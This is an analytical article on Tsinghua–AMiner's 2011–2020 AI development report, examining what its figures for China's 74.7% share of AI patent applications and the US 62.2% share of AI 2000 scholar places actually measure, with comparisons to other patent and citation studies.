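# The Tsinghua–AMiner report on AI, 2011–2020: China's patent share and the US lead in research

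## What the report is and what it says

Tsinghua University's *人工智能发展报告 2020*, the decade report for short, is a Chinese-language survey of artificial intelligence from 2011 to 2020. Its cover also carries an English title, *Report on Artificial Intelligence Development 2011-2020*. Its 227 numbered pages cover the field's history, the main techniques, the researchers, patents, commercial uses and government policy. Press coverage repeatedly cites two of its figures, China's 74.7% share of the world's AI patent applications and the United States' 62.2% share of places on a list of influential AI scholars.

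The decade report gives no country shares of highly cited papers. From page 36 on, it ranks the most cited papers by subfield. The second figure is commonly paraphrased as an American lead in "highly cited papers", a mistake that probably comes from the scholar list, which ranks people by the citations their papers receive. The report bases its case for US leadership on that list, on the number of papers each country published in selected journals and conferences, and on those papers' average citations.

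### Authors and contents

Two bodies issued the decade report: the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Tsinghua University in Beijing founded in June 2018, and a research centre for "knowledge intelligence" that Tsinghua runs jointly with the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The last page names three advisers (Li Juanzi, Tang Jie and Liu Debing), six writers and two people who supplied data. In the copyright notice on page 226, the team behind AMiner, Tsinghua's database of papers and researchers, claims sole copyright. The team says the material comes from automatic analysis of its data, and it does not guarantee that the results are accurate or complete.

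Tang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, leads AMiner, which went online in 2006. Tsinghua University calls it "an AI-enabled research network analysis system" in a profile of Tang. Its software collects papers, identifies which of several people with the same name wrote each one, and extracts the authors' employers and countries. The team can use those records to count a country's papers or researchers. AMiner held data on more than 230 million papers, 130 million researchers and 750 million citation links by the time of the decade report.

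The same two Tsinghua bodies had already used AMiner data for Tsinghua University's *AI 2000 人工智能全球 2000 位最具影响力学者* (2020), with technical support from the company Zhipu AI. The 62.2% figure comes from this list, which has up to 100 highly cited scholars in each of 20 subfields, 2,000 places in all. The patent data in the decade report come from a separate database, Mochuang (墨创).

Most of the decade report is closer to a textbook than to a statistical yearbook. The longest chapter, at 110 pages, goes through the 20 subfields, from machine learning and computer vision to databases and computer networks, explaining the concepts and charting which research topics rose or fell. Other chapters review the Turing Award, the main prize in computing, and the consultancy Gartner's yearly estimates of how mature each technology is. Long passages cover AI in medicine, finance, cities, education and manufacturing,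 and the AI strategies of the main economies. The final chapter discusses export controls, and in it the authors warn that worsening relations with the United States could harm Chinese research and training. The comparisons of countries by papers, scholars and patents take up about 20 pages, including the five-page patent chapter.

The report opens with ten "core findings". The sixth gives the US share of scholars and the ninth the patent totals. According to the fifth, Chinese research output is close behind that of the United States in more than ten subfields, including natural language processing and machine learning, and is the largest in the world in multimedia and the internet of things. It also lists human–computer interaction, knowledge engineering, robotics, computer graphics and the theory of computation as areas where China is behind. In the seventh, the report notes that Tsinghua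 itself is the only Chinese institution among the ten with the most scholars on the AI 2000 list. The national paper counts and citation averages appear only in the body of the report, on pages 22 and 23.

### Patents, papers and citations

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, for a limited time and within the territory of the office that issued it. To get one, a person or company files a patent application, and examiners check, among other things, whether the invention is new. If the office issues the patent, this is called a patent grant. The office may refuse an application, and applicants can withdraw one or let it lapse, so a count of applications includes some that never become patents.

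A patent protects an invention only where it is granted, which complicates international counts. A firm that files first in China and then in the United States and Japan has made three applications for one invention. The two later filings can claim the date of the first, known as its priority. Analysts who want to count inventions group such filings into a patent family. *新一代信息技术产业专利态势分析* (2021), a Wuhan University Library study of information-technology patents, defines a family as all the applications, grants and amended texts that different countries publish under the same priority. If the Chinese and US offices grant the firm's patent and the Japanese office refuses it, a statistician could correctly report three applications, two grants or one family. The headline figures in the decade report are for applications.

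A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier one, and researchers use the number of citations as a rough sign of a paper's influence. Mean citations are a country's total citations divided by its number of papers. A few heavily cited papers can raise this average. The most cited paper in the decade report, a 2016 paper on image recognition, had 66,187 citations, which would add about 2.2 to the mean of a country with 30,000 papers.

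Governments and analysts count patents and papers because the records are public and dated, and name the people and organisations responsible. Thomas and Murdick (2020), in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommend using patent data to see which areas of AI are developing fast, which countries are active and which organisations hold the key inventions. The Tsinghua–AMiner report similarly calls patents the applied form of innovation and treats the number of AI papers as a reflection of a country's research strength. Both counts mainly measure activity, and how well they also indicate quality depends on what they include.

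### The headline figures

Page numbers in the table are those printed in the decade report. In the report, a "high-level paper" (高水平论文) means any paper in one of 44 journals and conferences that the authors selected, regardless of how often it has been cited.

| Measure | World | China | United States | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications, 2011–2020 | 521,264 | 389,571 (74.7%) | 47,260 (9.1%) | 172–173 |
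| High-level papers, 2011–2020 | no total given | 22,686 | 33,255 | 22 |
| Mean citations per high-level paper | no figure given | 31.88 | 44.99 | 23 |
| Places on the AI 2000 list | 2,000 | 196 (9.8%) | 1,244 (62.2%) | 161–162 |

The American share of 9.1% is calculated here from the two totals. The report instead gives a ratio of 8.2 Chinese applications for every American one. Although the title covers 2011–2020, the patent data end in August 2020 (footnote, p. 172). The Chinese name for the third measure, 平均引用率, literally means "average citation rate", but a value of 44.99 makes sense only as citations per paper.

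On page 160, the report gives China 25,418 AI papers instead of 22,686, without reconciling the two figures. The 2,000 places on the AI 2000 list belong to 1,833 people, because some scholars hold places in more than one subfield, so the 62.2% is a share of places rather than people.

### The January and April releases

The decade report's cover is dated 2020, but its writers cannot have finished it before the end of November, because page 32 describes the victory of AlphaFold, an AI system from the company DeepMind, in a protein-structure contest on 30 November 2020. The serial number on the last page, AITR-21-01, points to 2021. The report was public by 25 January 2021, when Synced published *Tsinghua AI Report*, a news item that included the 389,571 applications, the 74.7% share and the ratio of 8.2.

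Chinese state media nevertheless treated it as new in April. CGTN, the international broadcaster, reported that a "China Artificial Intelligence Development Report 2020" had come out on a Sunday at an industry conference in Suzhou. China Daily's *Top 10 Chinese cities by AI innovation power* (2021) places the release at an annual AI meeting in Jiangsu, Suzhou's province, on 11 and 12 April, and gives the exact totals, 521,264 and 389,571.

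The coverage leaves little doubt that both releases contained the same statistics. CGTN gave 1,244 American and 196 Chinese scholars, and listed the same five subfields in which China had to catch up. CnTechPost's *China ranks first in AI patent applications, 7.2 times more than US* (2021), which covered the Suzhou conference, matches the January document in more detail. It gives 72,737 applications for Guangdong province and lists the same ten leading Chinese applicants, five companies and five universities, in the same order. Both also put Guangdong's total 42.8% above Beijing's 50,906, although the correct rounding is 42.9%. The "7.2 times more" in CnTechPost's headline is equivalent to the Tsinghua ratio of 8.2 times as many.

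The list of issuers did change. The January cover names two institutions, while Xinhua's *China tops world in AI patents* (2021), published in July, credits three, including the Chinese Association of Artificial Intelligence. The association most likely joined as a co-issuer for the conference launch. Someone may also have revised the wording for April, but the figures reported in the press did not change. In September, Zhang's *Science award signals China's inroads on frontier of 'deep blue'* (2021) credited the figures to Tsinghua's report alone and dated it to April. The January document is the one to use for tracing the figures to their origin.

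By then the figures had also begun to circulate without a source. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, had helped to organise a conference in China. Its notice about the conference, *China Leads the World in AI Related Patent Filing* (2021), repeats 389,571 and 74.7% without naming the report, so a reader could easily take them for WIPO's own statistics. They match the report's figures to the last digit, so it is very unlikely that anyone at WIPO had counted independently.

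### Other Chinese counts

Several other Chinese reports from the same months have similar titles and very different totals. The one most easily confused with the decade report gives a figure of about 440,000 applications. *China leads in world AI patent rankings* (赵, 2021) attributes that figure to a patent-services platform and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, and gives the period as 2010 to 2020. Both totals appeared in coverage of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2021, and both reports put China more than seven times ahead of the United States.

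The extra year might explain some of the difference between 389,571 and 440,000, but it cannot explain why the company rankings differ. In the figures that 赵 reports, the search company Baidu leads with 9,017 applications and Tencent follows with 8,840. In the decade report, the electricity company State Grid comes first with 3,261, while Tencent has 3,072 and Baidu has 1,976. Baidu's gap may be partly due to corporate names, because the Tsinghua chart lists only one Baidu subsidiary. Even so, the two teams clearly used different sets of patents.

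China Daily's *Innovations in AI Go Full Steam Ahead* (2020) gives a third total, from two agencies under the industry ministry, which counted 694,000 AI-related applications in China by the end of October 2020. That is 78% more than the Tsinghua team found. "AI patent" has no official definition, so each team uses its own, based on keywords, technical categories and dates. A share calculated from one report's count for China and another's world total is therefore meaningless. Dividing 440,000 by the Tsinghua world total, for example, would give China 84%, a share that neither team reported.

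Two more reports came out in the autumn of 2020. Xinhua's *China's AI-related patent filings register double-digit growth* (2020) covers a study of China's "new generation" of AI that counted just over 30,000 filings in 2019 alone. People's Daily Online's *China tops world in AI patent applications* (2020) cites the *China Internet Development Report 2020*, which said that China had just passed the United States for the first time. That claim must be based on a different method from the Tsinghua report's, which put China's total over the decade at eight times the US total.

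China Daily's *AI industry in China gaining global influence* (2022) gives China 70.9% of the world's AI patents by 2021, but this is not evidence of a decline from the Tsinghua report's 74.7%. The article puts the Chinese total at 80,785, about a fifth of the Tsinghua figure, so it must count something else, perhaps patents granted or a single year's filings.

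## What the 74.7% patent share measures

The patent figures in the decade report come from a keyword search. The authors searched Mochuang, a global patent database, for AI terms in the titles and abstracts of documents from 2011 to 2020. Industry experts and patent examiners chose the terms together. Apart from a footnote on the August 2020 cut-off, the patent chapter (pages 172 to 176) gives no further account of the method. The authors do not disclose:

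- the keywords
- how many patents the search wrongly included or missed
- whether the total includes utility models, a cheaper Chinese form of protection that lasts 10 years instead of 20
- whether they merged patent families or counted every filing
- whether "country" means the filing office or the applicant's home
- whether the years are those of filing or of publication

### How wide the search was

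The keywords probably matter most. China's patent office (CNIPA 2020) cited a study that found 91,838 Chinese AI applications as of November 2019. Less than a year later, agencies of the industry ministry counted 694,000, more than seven times as many. Thomas and Murdick combined keywords with the technical codes that patent offices assign, and found 230,855 published AI applications worldwide between January 2000 and March 2020. That is less than half the Tsinghua total, even though their count covers a period twice as long.

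Anyone can rerun WIPO's search for AI patents, because its online index, *PATENTSCOPE人工智能索引*, lists the search phrases and codes for each branch of AI. For the decade report, the best clue to what counted as an AI patent is its worldwide ranking of applicants. Canon comes first, and according to the report, the great majority of its patents concern imaging. The chart's axis runs to 14,000, which suggests that Canon has more than 10,000 applications. The Japan Patent Office's *AI関連発明の出願動向調査（国際編）* (2025), which covers "core" AI, counts only 9,762 patent families for all of Japan. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one family can contain several applications. Even so, the Tsinghua search probably included many patents on ordinary camera technology.

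Utility models may matter less, because they protect only objects with a physical shape and structure, which rules out software. Thomas and Murdick put them at about 3% of Chinese AI patents, though a keyword search could find more, for example among devices described as "intelligent". According to its statistical yearbook for 2020, CNIPA received 2,926,633 applications for utility models that year, nearly twice the 1,497,159 it received for invention patents, which have a 20-year term.

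The search also came too early to cover the whole decade. Most patent offices keep an application secret for 18 months, so a search in August 2020 could have found nearly all applications filed before about February 2019, some of those filed later, and none from the last four months of 2020. The totals for 2019 and 2020 are therefore too low, at a time when AI filings were growing fast. Chinese law also lets applicants ask for early publication. If they did so more often than applicants elsewhere, China's share would look larger than it was.

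### One invention under six rules

Suppose engineers at a South Korean company invent a camera that recognises faces. The company applies for a patent first in the United States, then in South Korea and China. The American and Chinese offices grant one, and the Korean office is still examining the application.

| Counting rule | Total | Credit goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, by filing office | 3 | United States 1, South Korea 1, China 1 |
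| Applications, by origin | 3 | South Korea 3 |
| Grants, by filing office | 2 | United States 1, China 1 |
| Grants, by origin | 2 | South Korea 2 |
| Families, by office of first filing | 1 | United States 1 |
| Families, by origin | 1 | South Korea 1 |

South Korea's credit for its own invention ranges from zero to three. Public datasets also differ in how they assign credit. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026) assigns each family to the office of first filing, so the camera would count as American. *Utility patents granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy, and related advances* (2026), from the US government's science statistics centre (NCSES), uses the inventor's residence, so the camera would count as Korean.

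The counting rule affects China's share more than most countries' because Chinese applicants seldom file abroad. Counting each patent family once would shrink the American and Japanese totals more than the Chinese one, which would raise China's share. Counting by filing office would also raise it, since China's total would then include the applications that foreign companies file there.

### Filing office or home country

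The headline arithmetic is sound: the totals do give China 74.7% of the world's applications and 8.2 times the American number.

The chart of leading countries on page 173 is captioned as a top ten but shows only six values: 389,571, 47,260, 33,752, 22,903, 19,529 and 8,249. They add up to exactly 521,264, the world total. Applicants from more than six countries certainly filed AI patents in those years, so a chart by applicants' home country would need an "other" category to reach that total. A chart by filing office could reach it without one if the search covered only six offices, such as the five largest and WIPO, which receives international applications. The accompanying text names China, the United States, Japan and South Korea, but does not explain how the rest of the total breaks down.

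Judging by the company rankings, a count by filing office seems somewhat more likely. Tencent ranks just ahead of the phone maker OPPO among applicants in China, yet the worldwide top ten includes OPPO and omits Tencent. That would make sense if the Chinese ranking covers only applications at the Chinese office, because OPPO could overtake Tencent once its foreign filings count. Inconsistent company names could produce the same result. However, all ten names in the Chinese ranking are Chinese, while a ranking of everyone who files in China might be expected to include Samsung or Canon.

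In 2020, domestic applicants filed about 90% of the invention applications at China's patent office. If the same was true of AI over the decade, foreign applicants filed about 39,000 of China's 389,571 AI applications. Counting those as foreign would lower China's share from 74.7% to about 67%, still a clear majority.

Whichever rule the report used, China's total comes from a very large number of applicants. The ten largest together account for 21,350 applications, 5.5% of the national total. State Grid, the largest, ranks fifth in the world, behind Canon, Sony, Samsung and IBM. Worldwide, just under half of applicants are companies, 16.6% are universities, and 30.5% are in an "other" group that the report doesn't explain and that may consist largely of individuals.

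### Later figures near 75%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 to China and 12.1% to the United States. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), which covers only generative AI, attributes more than 43,000 of the 56,670 patent families published in 2024 and 2025, or about 76%, to inventors in China.

One of these numbers is a share of grants in a single year, and the other is a share of families in a branch of AI that barely existed for most of the 2010s, so they don't confirm the 2020 figure. The Stanford series points to a much lower Chinese share of grants over the whole decade. The American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015, and China's has risen from below 20% to its present level over the past ten years.

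CNIPA's *China Busiest in Mapping AI Patents* summarises a 2018 report from a different Tsinghua institute, in which 74% is the combined share of the world's AI patents held by China, the United States and Japan. China was only slightly ahead of the other two.

*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), counts the AI patents that each country's office granted from 2010 to 2023, a period that includes the whole Tsinghua decade. The totals were 659,504 in the United States and 651,629 in China, a ratio of about one to one, compared with 8.2 to one in the Tsinghua report. China has led in yearly grants only since 2020, but in 2023 it granted 183,302 AI patents and the United States granted 48,197.

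Definitions explain part of the spread here too. Fang and colleagues find more AI grants in China alone in 2023 than Stanford HAI finds worldwide in 2024 (131,121). The Japan Patent Office figures show 441,319 Chinese patent families and 52,539 American ones, a ratio of 8.4 to one, which is close to the Tsinghua ratio. This supports a large Chinese lead in filings better than the matching percentages do, but the figures count families instead of applications, and the data run several years later.

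China also leads in patents generally. In 2025 it accounted for about 1.9 million of the world's 3.9 million patent applications of every kind, or 49%, which is well below the 74.7% share reported for AI. Compared with the United States, however, China's lead is about the same in AI as in patents overall. According to Fang and colleagues, China granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2023, and 3.9 times as many patents overall.

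National totals can also depend on the filing policy of a single company. Japan's generative AI patent families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, and WIPO attributes most of the increase to SoftBank, which published nearly 3,000. OpenAI, which seems to rely more on secrecy and speed than on patents, had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025.

### The quality objection

Many critics doubt that China invents as much as its patent totals suggest. Chinese companies can receive subsidies and tax breaks for filing patents, which rewards quantity. Thomas and Murdick review this argument and the two statistics its supporters cite most often, both of which cover all technologies, not only AI.

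In 2017, the grant rate at China's patent office (CNIPA) was 26% for domestic applicants and 68% for foreign ones. These rates appear to be the year's grants divided by the same year's applications. CNIPA's yearbook lists 1,245,709 domestic applications for invention patents in 2017, and the office granted about 327,000 to domestic applicants, which gives 26%. Such a ratio understates success when filings are rising, because most of the year's applications are still waiting for a decision. Chinese applicants can take three years to request an examination. A better measure is the share of examined applications that succeed. In 2019 the office examined 1.02 million applications and granted 453,000, about 44%, which is not far below the American rate of just over 50%.

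The other statistic is the share of applications filed abroad, which in 2016 was only 4% for Chinese applicants and over 40% for Americans. The Chinese share is low partly because the domestic total is so large. The official figure for that year was 1,204,981, so 4% would imply about 50,000 applications abroad. The gap in the number of foreign filings is smaller and has been closing. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese filings abroad rose from 29,000 to 66,000, and American ones from 213,000 to 230,000. Filing abroad is expensive, so applicants who do it probably expect the invention to earn money. By that standard China was still well behind in 2018, with less than a third of the American number.

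For AI, legal status and citations are more useful. About 32% of the Chinese patent families in the Japan Patent Office data include a patent in force, compared with 40% of the American ones. If only those families are counted, China has 6.8 times as many as the United States, down from 8.4 times. More than half of the Chinese families were awaiting a decision, so the ratio could move in either direction.

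The US lead is much clearer in citations. Stanford HAI finds that American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents 29.8%. Some of the gap exists because Chinese patents are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. But an estimated 44% of Chinese AI patents are still uncited ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones. Age is a weaker explanation for this difference, because the patents are compared at the same age. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country, and citation habits differ between patent offices. The evidence suggests that the average Chinese AI patent has had less influence than the average American one, but it cannot show how much less.

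### Stock prices and the direction of learning

Fang and colleagues give the most detailed reply to the critics. They first had to decide which patents concern AI. The US patent office had published a dataset for this purpose, but they report that its classifier has a precision of 40.5% (the share of patents labelled as AI that really are AI) and a recall of 37.5% (the share of real AI patents that it finds). They took a language model already trained on patent texts and trained it further on the office's hand-labelled examples. On examples set aside for testing, it reached 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall.

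Those scores apply to American patents. For China, the team ran the classifier on English versions of the abstracts and claims, then checked the results indirectly. Chinese patents labelled as AI cited American AI patents more often than other Chinese patents did, and used more similar vocabulary. These checks make the labels credible but don't give an error rate for China. The definition is also broad enough that about a fifth of all patents each country granted in 2023 count as AI.

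To test whether the patents have any value, the team looked at share prices. When an office grants a patent to a listed company, the company's share price may rise or fall by more than the market as a whole. The size of that movement in the days around the grant gives an estimate of what investors think the patent is worth. By this measure, AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries, in all seven subfields the team compared. If Chinese companies had filed AI patents mainly to collect subsidies, investors should have placed little value on them.

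This is good evidence against the view that China's AI patents are mostly worthless, but it compares AI patents with other patents from the same country, and the average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one, which the team attributes to the size of the two markets. A patent could also raise a company's share price by bringing in a subsidy. The test covers only listed companies, while universities file many of China's AI patents. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, extends the result to universities, although the paper it summarises explains that share prices cannot be used to value the patents of unlisted bodies.

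Fang and colleagues used citations to assess patents from universities, research institutes and state-owned companies. Chinese private companies directed 53% of their AI citations to patents from these bodies and 47% to patents from other private companies. The private sector evidently finds some state-sector research useful, though many state-sector patents could still have no citations at all.

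The team also measured how much each country draws on the other's work. For Chinese AI patents, the calculation is:

(citations to US patents ÷ stock of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ stock of Chinese patents)

A result of 1 means that Chinese inventors are as likely to cite an American patent as a Chinese one, after allowing for how many of each exist. If there were one million American patents and two million Chinese ones, and Chinese inventors cited the American patents 100 times and the Chinese patents 400 times, the result would be 0.5, which indicates a preference for domestic work.

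By this measure, Chinese and American patents have cited each other more intensively since about 2005, despite the political tension. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less heavily than other American patents do. This imbalance is greatest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

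Stanford HAI reports the opposite pattern, in which American filings often cite Chinese patents but Chinese filings cite American patents much less often. The difference may come from the method, because Stanford HAI's figures are shares of all citations and are not adjusted for the number of patents each country has. American applicants also have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier work, which makes their citation lists longer. The adjusted measure is the better guide to which country depends more on the other's patents, but patent examiners add some citations themselves, so a citation does not always mean that the inventor learned from the earlier patent.

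## What the US lead in research measures

Tsinghua University bases its finding of a US lead in research on paper counts, mean citations and AI 2000 places. All three measures are based on papers in the same 44 conferences and journals, so they are not independent tests of that lead.

### The 44 venues

The Tsinghua–AMiner report based its list of venues on the top-rated ones in two classifications, the China Computer Federation's catalogue and the subject system of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society. It then drew on expert advice and added leading venues in newer fields. The final list has 40 conferences and only four journals, which suits computer science, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Since a Chinese society drew up one of the two starting lists, a pro-American choice of venues is unlikely to explain the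 US lead.

The 44 venues cover 20 subfields. The Tsinghua–AMiner report classes seven of these as core AI technologies: machine learning, natural language processing, knowledge engineering, information retrieval, computer vision, speech recognition and robotics. The other 13 are "extension" technologies (外延技术), including databases, computer networks, the theory of computation, chips and the internet of things. Only 17 of the venues belong to the core fields.

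Every paper in a listed venue counts, whatever its topic. An article on antennas in *IEEE Transactions on Wireless Communications* therefore counts as a high-level AI paper, as does a proof about graph algorithms at the ACM's theory conference. The patent figures came from a search for AI keywords, so a patent on the same antenna would count only if its title or abstract contained one of them. The paper count leaves out AI research in general science journals, such as DeepMind's *Nature* article on its Go-playing program AlphaGo, and everything in Chinese-language journals. China's lead in patents and the American lead in research thus cover different groups of technologies.

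### Paper counts that disagree

On page 22 of the decade report, the United States has 1.47 times as many high-level papers as China. The higher Chinese total in chapter 6, 25,418 papers, is unlikely to be a misprint, because the top ten countries by number of papers include Italy in chapter 4 and Singapore instead in chapter 6. The two chapters probably use different extracts from AMiner, or different rules for assigning papers to countries.

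Both counts may also miss many papers. Chapter 6 credits the United States with almost 40% of the world's AI papers, which implies a world total of between 80,000 and 100,000. *人工智能全球 2000 位最具影响力学者报告* (2021), the next edition of the AI 2000 list, counts 178,254 papers from 49 venues for 2011 to 2020. It was produced by 清华-中国工程院知识智能联合研究中心, the joint centre that co-issued the decade report. Five extra venues could hardly double the total, so AMiner's software may have failed to identify a country for about half the papers. If it failed more often for one country than for another, the ratio of 1.47 is wrong by an unknown amount.

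A more serious conflict concerns individual subfields. Chapter 6 puts China ahead only in multimedia and the internet of things. Chapter 9, on export controls, puts China ahead of the United States in computer vision, speech recognition and natural language processing, measured by both high-level papers and patent applications.

The difference probably comes from how the papers were selected. Chapter 9 selects papers by keyword, whereas the subfields in chapter 6 appear to follow the venues. A paper on face recognition at the general AI conference AAAI would then count as "classic AI" in chapter 6 and as computer vision in chapter 9. The keyword method is closer to the one used for patents, so chapter 9 gives the report's closest comparison of papers and patents, and China leads in both there. However, the chapter covers only three subfields, which were chosen to illustrate Chinese strengths.

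Chapter 9 also reports that Chinese researchers overtook Americans in the number of papers on AI and machine learning in about 2008. That count cannot cover the same papers as chapter 4, in which the United States leads over the whole following decade. It most likely covers a much wider set of publications.

### Mean citations and joint papers

Of the American papers, 18.53% have a Chinese co-author, and 27.16% of the Chinese papers have an American co-author. Both percentages come to about 6,162 papers, so they evidently describe the same set, with each joint paper counted once for each country. The joint papers average 51.2 citations, more than either country's mean.

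The report does not specify whether the two national means include the joint papers. If they do, the joint papers account for about 315,000 of the roughly 723,000 citations to China's 22,686 papers, or 44%. Without them, China has 16,524 papers with about 408,000 citations, an average of 24.7 per paper. The same calculation gives 43.6 for the United States.

| | Papers | Mean citations | Papers without joint work | Mean without joint work |
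|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33,255 | 44.99 | 27,093 | 43.6 |
| China | 22,686 | 31.88 | 16,524 | 24.7 |

If the national means include joint papers, removing those papers raises the American lead in mean citations from 41% to 77%. If the means already exclude them, adding them gives 46.1 for the United States and 37.1 for China, which reduces the lead to 24%. The first reading is more natural, because the report presents the means as averages for each country's high-level papers, and its totals include joint work.

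The Tsinghua–AMiner report concludes that international collaboration makes research more influential, and this conclusion underlies its later warning about the harm from worsening relations. The averages do not prove it, because successful researchers may find foreign partners more easily.

A single paper could also account for the high joint average. The decade report attributes its most cited paper, on image recognition with 66,187 citations, to He Kaiming (何恺明) of Facebook's AI laboratory. He did the work at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news article. If AMiner recorded him under his later American employer and his co-authors under Chinese ones, the paper would count as a joint one. It would then contribute almost 11 citations to the joint average of 51.2. Without it, that average would be about 40.5,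 below the American one.

The age of papers is a bigger problem for comparing national means. Suppose every paper from every country receives four citations a year. An eight-year-old paper then has 32 citations and a two-year-old paper has 8. If three-quarters of a country's papers are eight years old and the rest are two years old, its mean is 26. If only a quarter are eight years old, its mean is 14. The first country appears almost twice as influential, although the papers are equally good.

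A chart in the 2021 edition of AI 2000 shows the United States ahead in yearly output early in the decade, with China passing it only recently. Chinese papers were therefore younger on average when AMiner counted their citations, and had had less time to collect them. A fairer test would compare papers from the same year and subfield, because citation levels also vary by subfield. The ten most cited papers in knowledge engineering have less than 2% as many citations as the ten most cited in machine learning. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 44.99 and 31.88 reflects influence.

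### How AI 2000 ranks people

AI 2000 avoids the problem of subfields by ranking scholars separately in each one. AMiner takes the papers published in each subfield's venues over the previous ten years and looks up their citations in Google Scholar. The ten scholars with the highest scores receive an award, and the next 90 receive an honourable mention.

The 2021 edition also gives the rule for dividing a paper's citations among its authors. The first author gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, except that the last author always gets 1/2. AMiner then scales the weights to add up to 100%. With four authors, the shares are 43%, 21%, 14% and 21%, so the first author of a paper with 66,187 citations would receive about 28,400 of them. The decade report does not mention this rule, and the 2020 list may have used a different one.

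One very successful paper can earn a researcher a high rank. Jimmy Ba, who co-wrote a 2015 paper on a standard method for training neural networks, ranked seventh in machine learning in 2021. AMiner then gave him an h-index of 6, meaning six of his papers had at least six citations each.

Equal quotas give small subfields disproportionate weight. In the 2021 edition, 21,646 scholars competed for the 100 places in machine learning, and only 1,259 for the 100 in computer systems. Databases, networks, systems and the theory of computation together account for 5% of the papers and 20% of the places. The seven core subfields have 57% of the papers but 35% of the places.

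The list's broad definition of AI makes it a poor match for the patent data, but it does not create the US lead, even though the United States is very strong in systems and networks. The centre's next report, *2022 年全球最具影响力人工智能学者（AI 2000）分析报告* (清华-中国工程院知识智能联合研究中心, 2022), gives national counts for every subfield. In the core subfields, the United States has 405 of 700 places (58%) and China has 53 (8%). In the others, the United States has 741 of 1,300 (57%) and China has 179 (14%). Limiting the list to core AI would therefore leave the American share almost unchanged and lower China's.

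The list also exaggerates differences in the overall number of scholars, because US scholars are concentrated at the very top. According to the decade report, the United States had 31.6% of the world's 155,408 AI scholars and 62.2% of the places on the list. China had 17,368 scholars, or 11.2% of the total, and 9.8% of the places. Some of the American advantage again comes from time, since a scholar whose main papers date from 2012 has had years longer to collect citations than one who began publishing in 2018.

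### Who counts as American

AI 2000 assigns scholars to countries by their current employer, regardless of their nationality or where they trained. The 2021 edition lists Kaiming He under the United States and his three co-authors on the image-recognition paper, Jian Sun, Shaoqing Ren and Xiangyu Zhang, under China, although all four worked on it in Beijing.

Such cases are common. The 2022 edition estimates that ethnic Chinese scholars held 628 places, 49% of them in the United States and 37% in China. The US portion is about 308 places, more than a quarter of the US total and more than China's total of 232. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe American strength in AI as "built on Chinese talent".

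Company ownership affects the American total too. Google alone had 185 places in the decade report, almost as many as China's 196. The 2021 edition lists David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind in London, as American, and the 2022 edition labels DeepMind an American institution. So at least some "American" places belong to people who work outside the US for US-owned companies.

China's total number of scholars depends on which territories are included. The decade report's chart of leading Chinese cities includes Hong Kong, with 36 scholars, and Taiwan, with three. Together they make up about a fifth of China's total.

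The 2021 edition also contains plain errors. It places Chengxiang Zhai, the top scholar in information retrieval, at the University of Illinois in one table and in Qatar in another. It lists the network scientist Jure Leskovec under the United States for data mining and under Japan for information retrieval.

The totals for individual institutions vary more between editions than they should. Tsinghua had 27 places in the decade report, 39 in the 2021 edition and 20 in the 2022 edition, while Google had 185, 135 and 181. Successive ten-year windows share nine years of papers, so real changes in influence should be gradual. Changes in venues, employers or AMiner's records probably caused much of the variation. These factors could explain a change of a few percentage points between editions, but the American lead is far too large to result from them.

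### Later editions of AI 2000

The later editions are the closest thing to a repeat of the original measurement.

| Edition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, in the decade report | 1,244 (62.2%) | 196 (9.8%) |
| 2020, as given in the 2022 edition | 1,123 (56.2%) | 196 (9.8%) |
| 2021 | 1,163 (58.2%) | 223 (11.2%) |
| 2022 | 1,146 (57.3%) | 232 (11.6%) |

In April 2021, the month in which Chinese state media reported the 62.2% figure as new, the same joint centre issued a newer edition with 58.2%. The 2022 edition lowered the American total for 2020 by 121, to 1,123, without explaining why. The American share fell by about five points in two years if the original total is used, but rose by about one point if the revised total is used. In either case, China's share grew slightly and the United States kept about five times as many places as China.

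The AMiner team at Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, now publishes the list. HKU's *Prof.Reynold Named 2026 AI 2000 Most Influential Scholar Honorable Mention in Database* reports that the 2026 edition draws on 291,877 papers from 2016 to 2025, by 457,356 scholars. The number of candidates has more than doubled since 2021, but the list still has 2,000 places. The new window leaves out the years before 2016, when the United States was furthest ahead, so a comparison by country would be a good test of how much those years contributed to the 62.2%.

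### Citations and talent in 2025 and 2026

China now ranks first in both AI publications and total citations, according to Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), a summary of Stanford HAI's latest AI Index. In the Tsinghua data, American papers had about twice as many total citations as Chinese ones. The two sources cover different publications, so the change cannot be measured exactly. A country can also lead in total citations with a lower average per paper if it publishes enough. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) also finds that China dominates, but it measures only each country's share of publications and leaves quality to future work.

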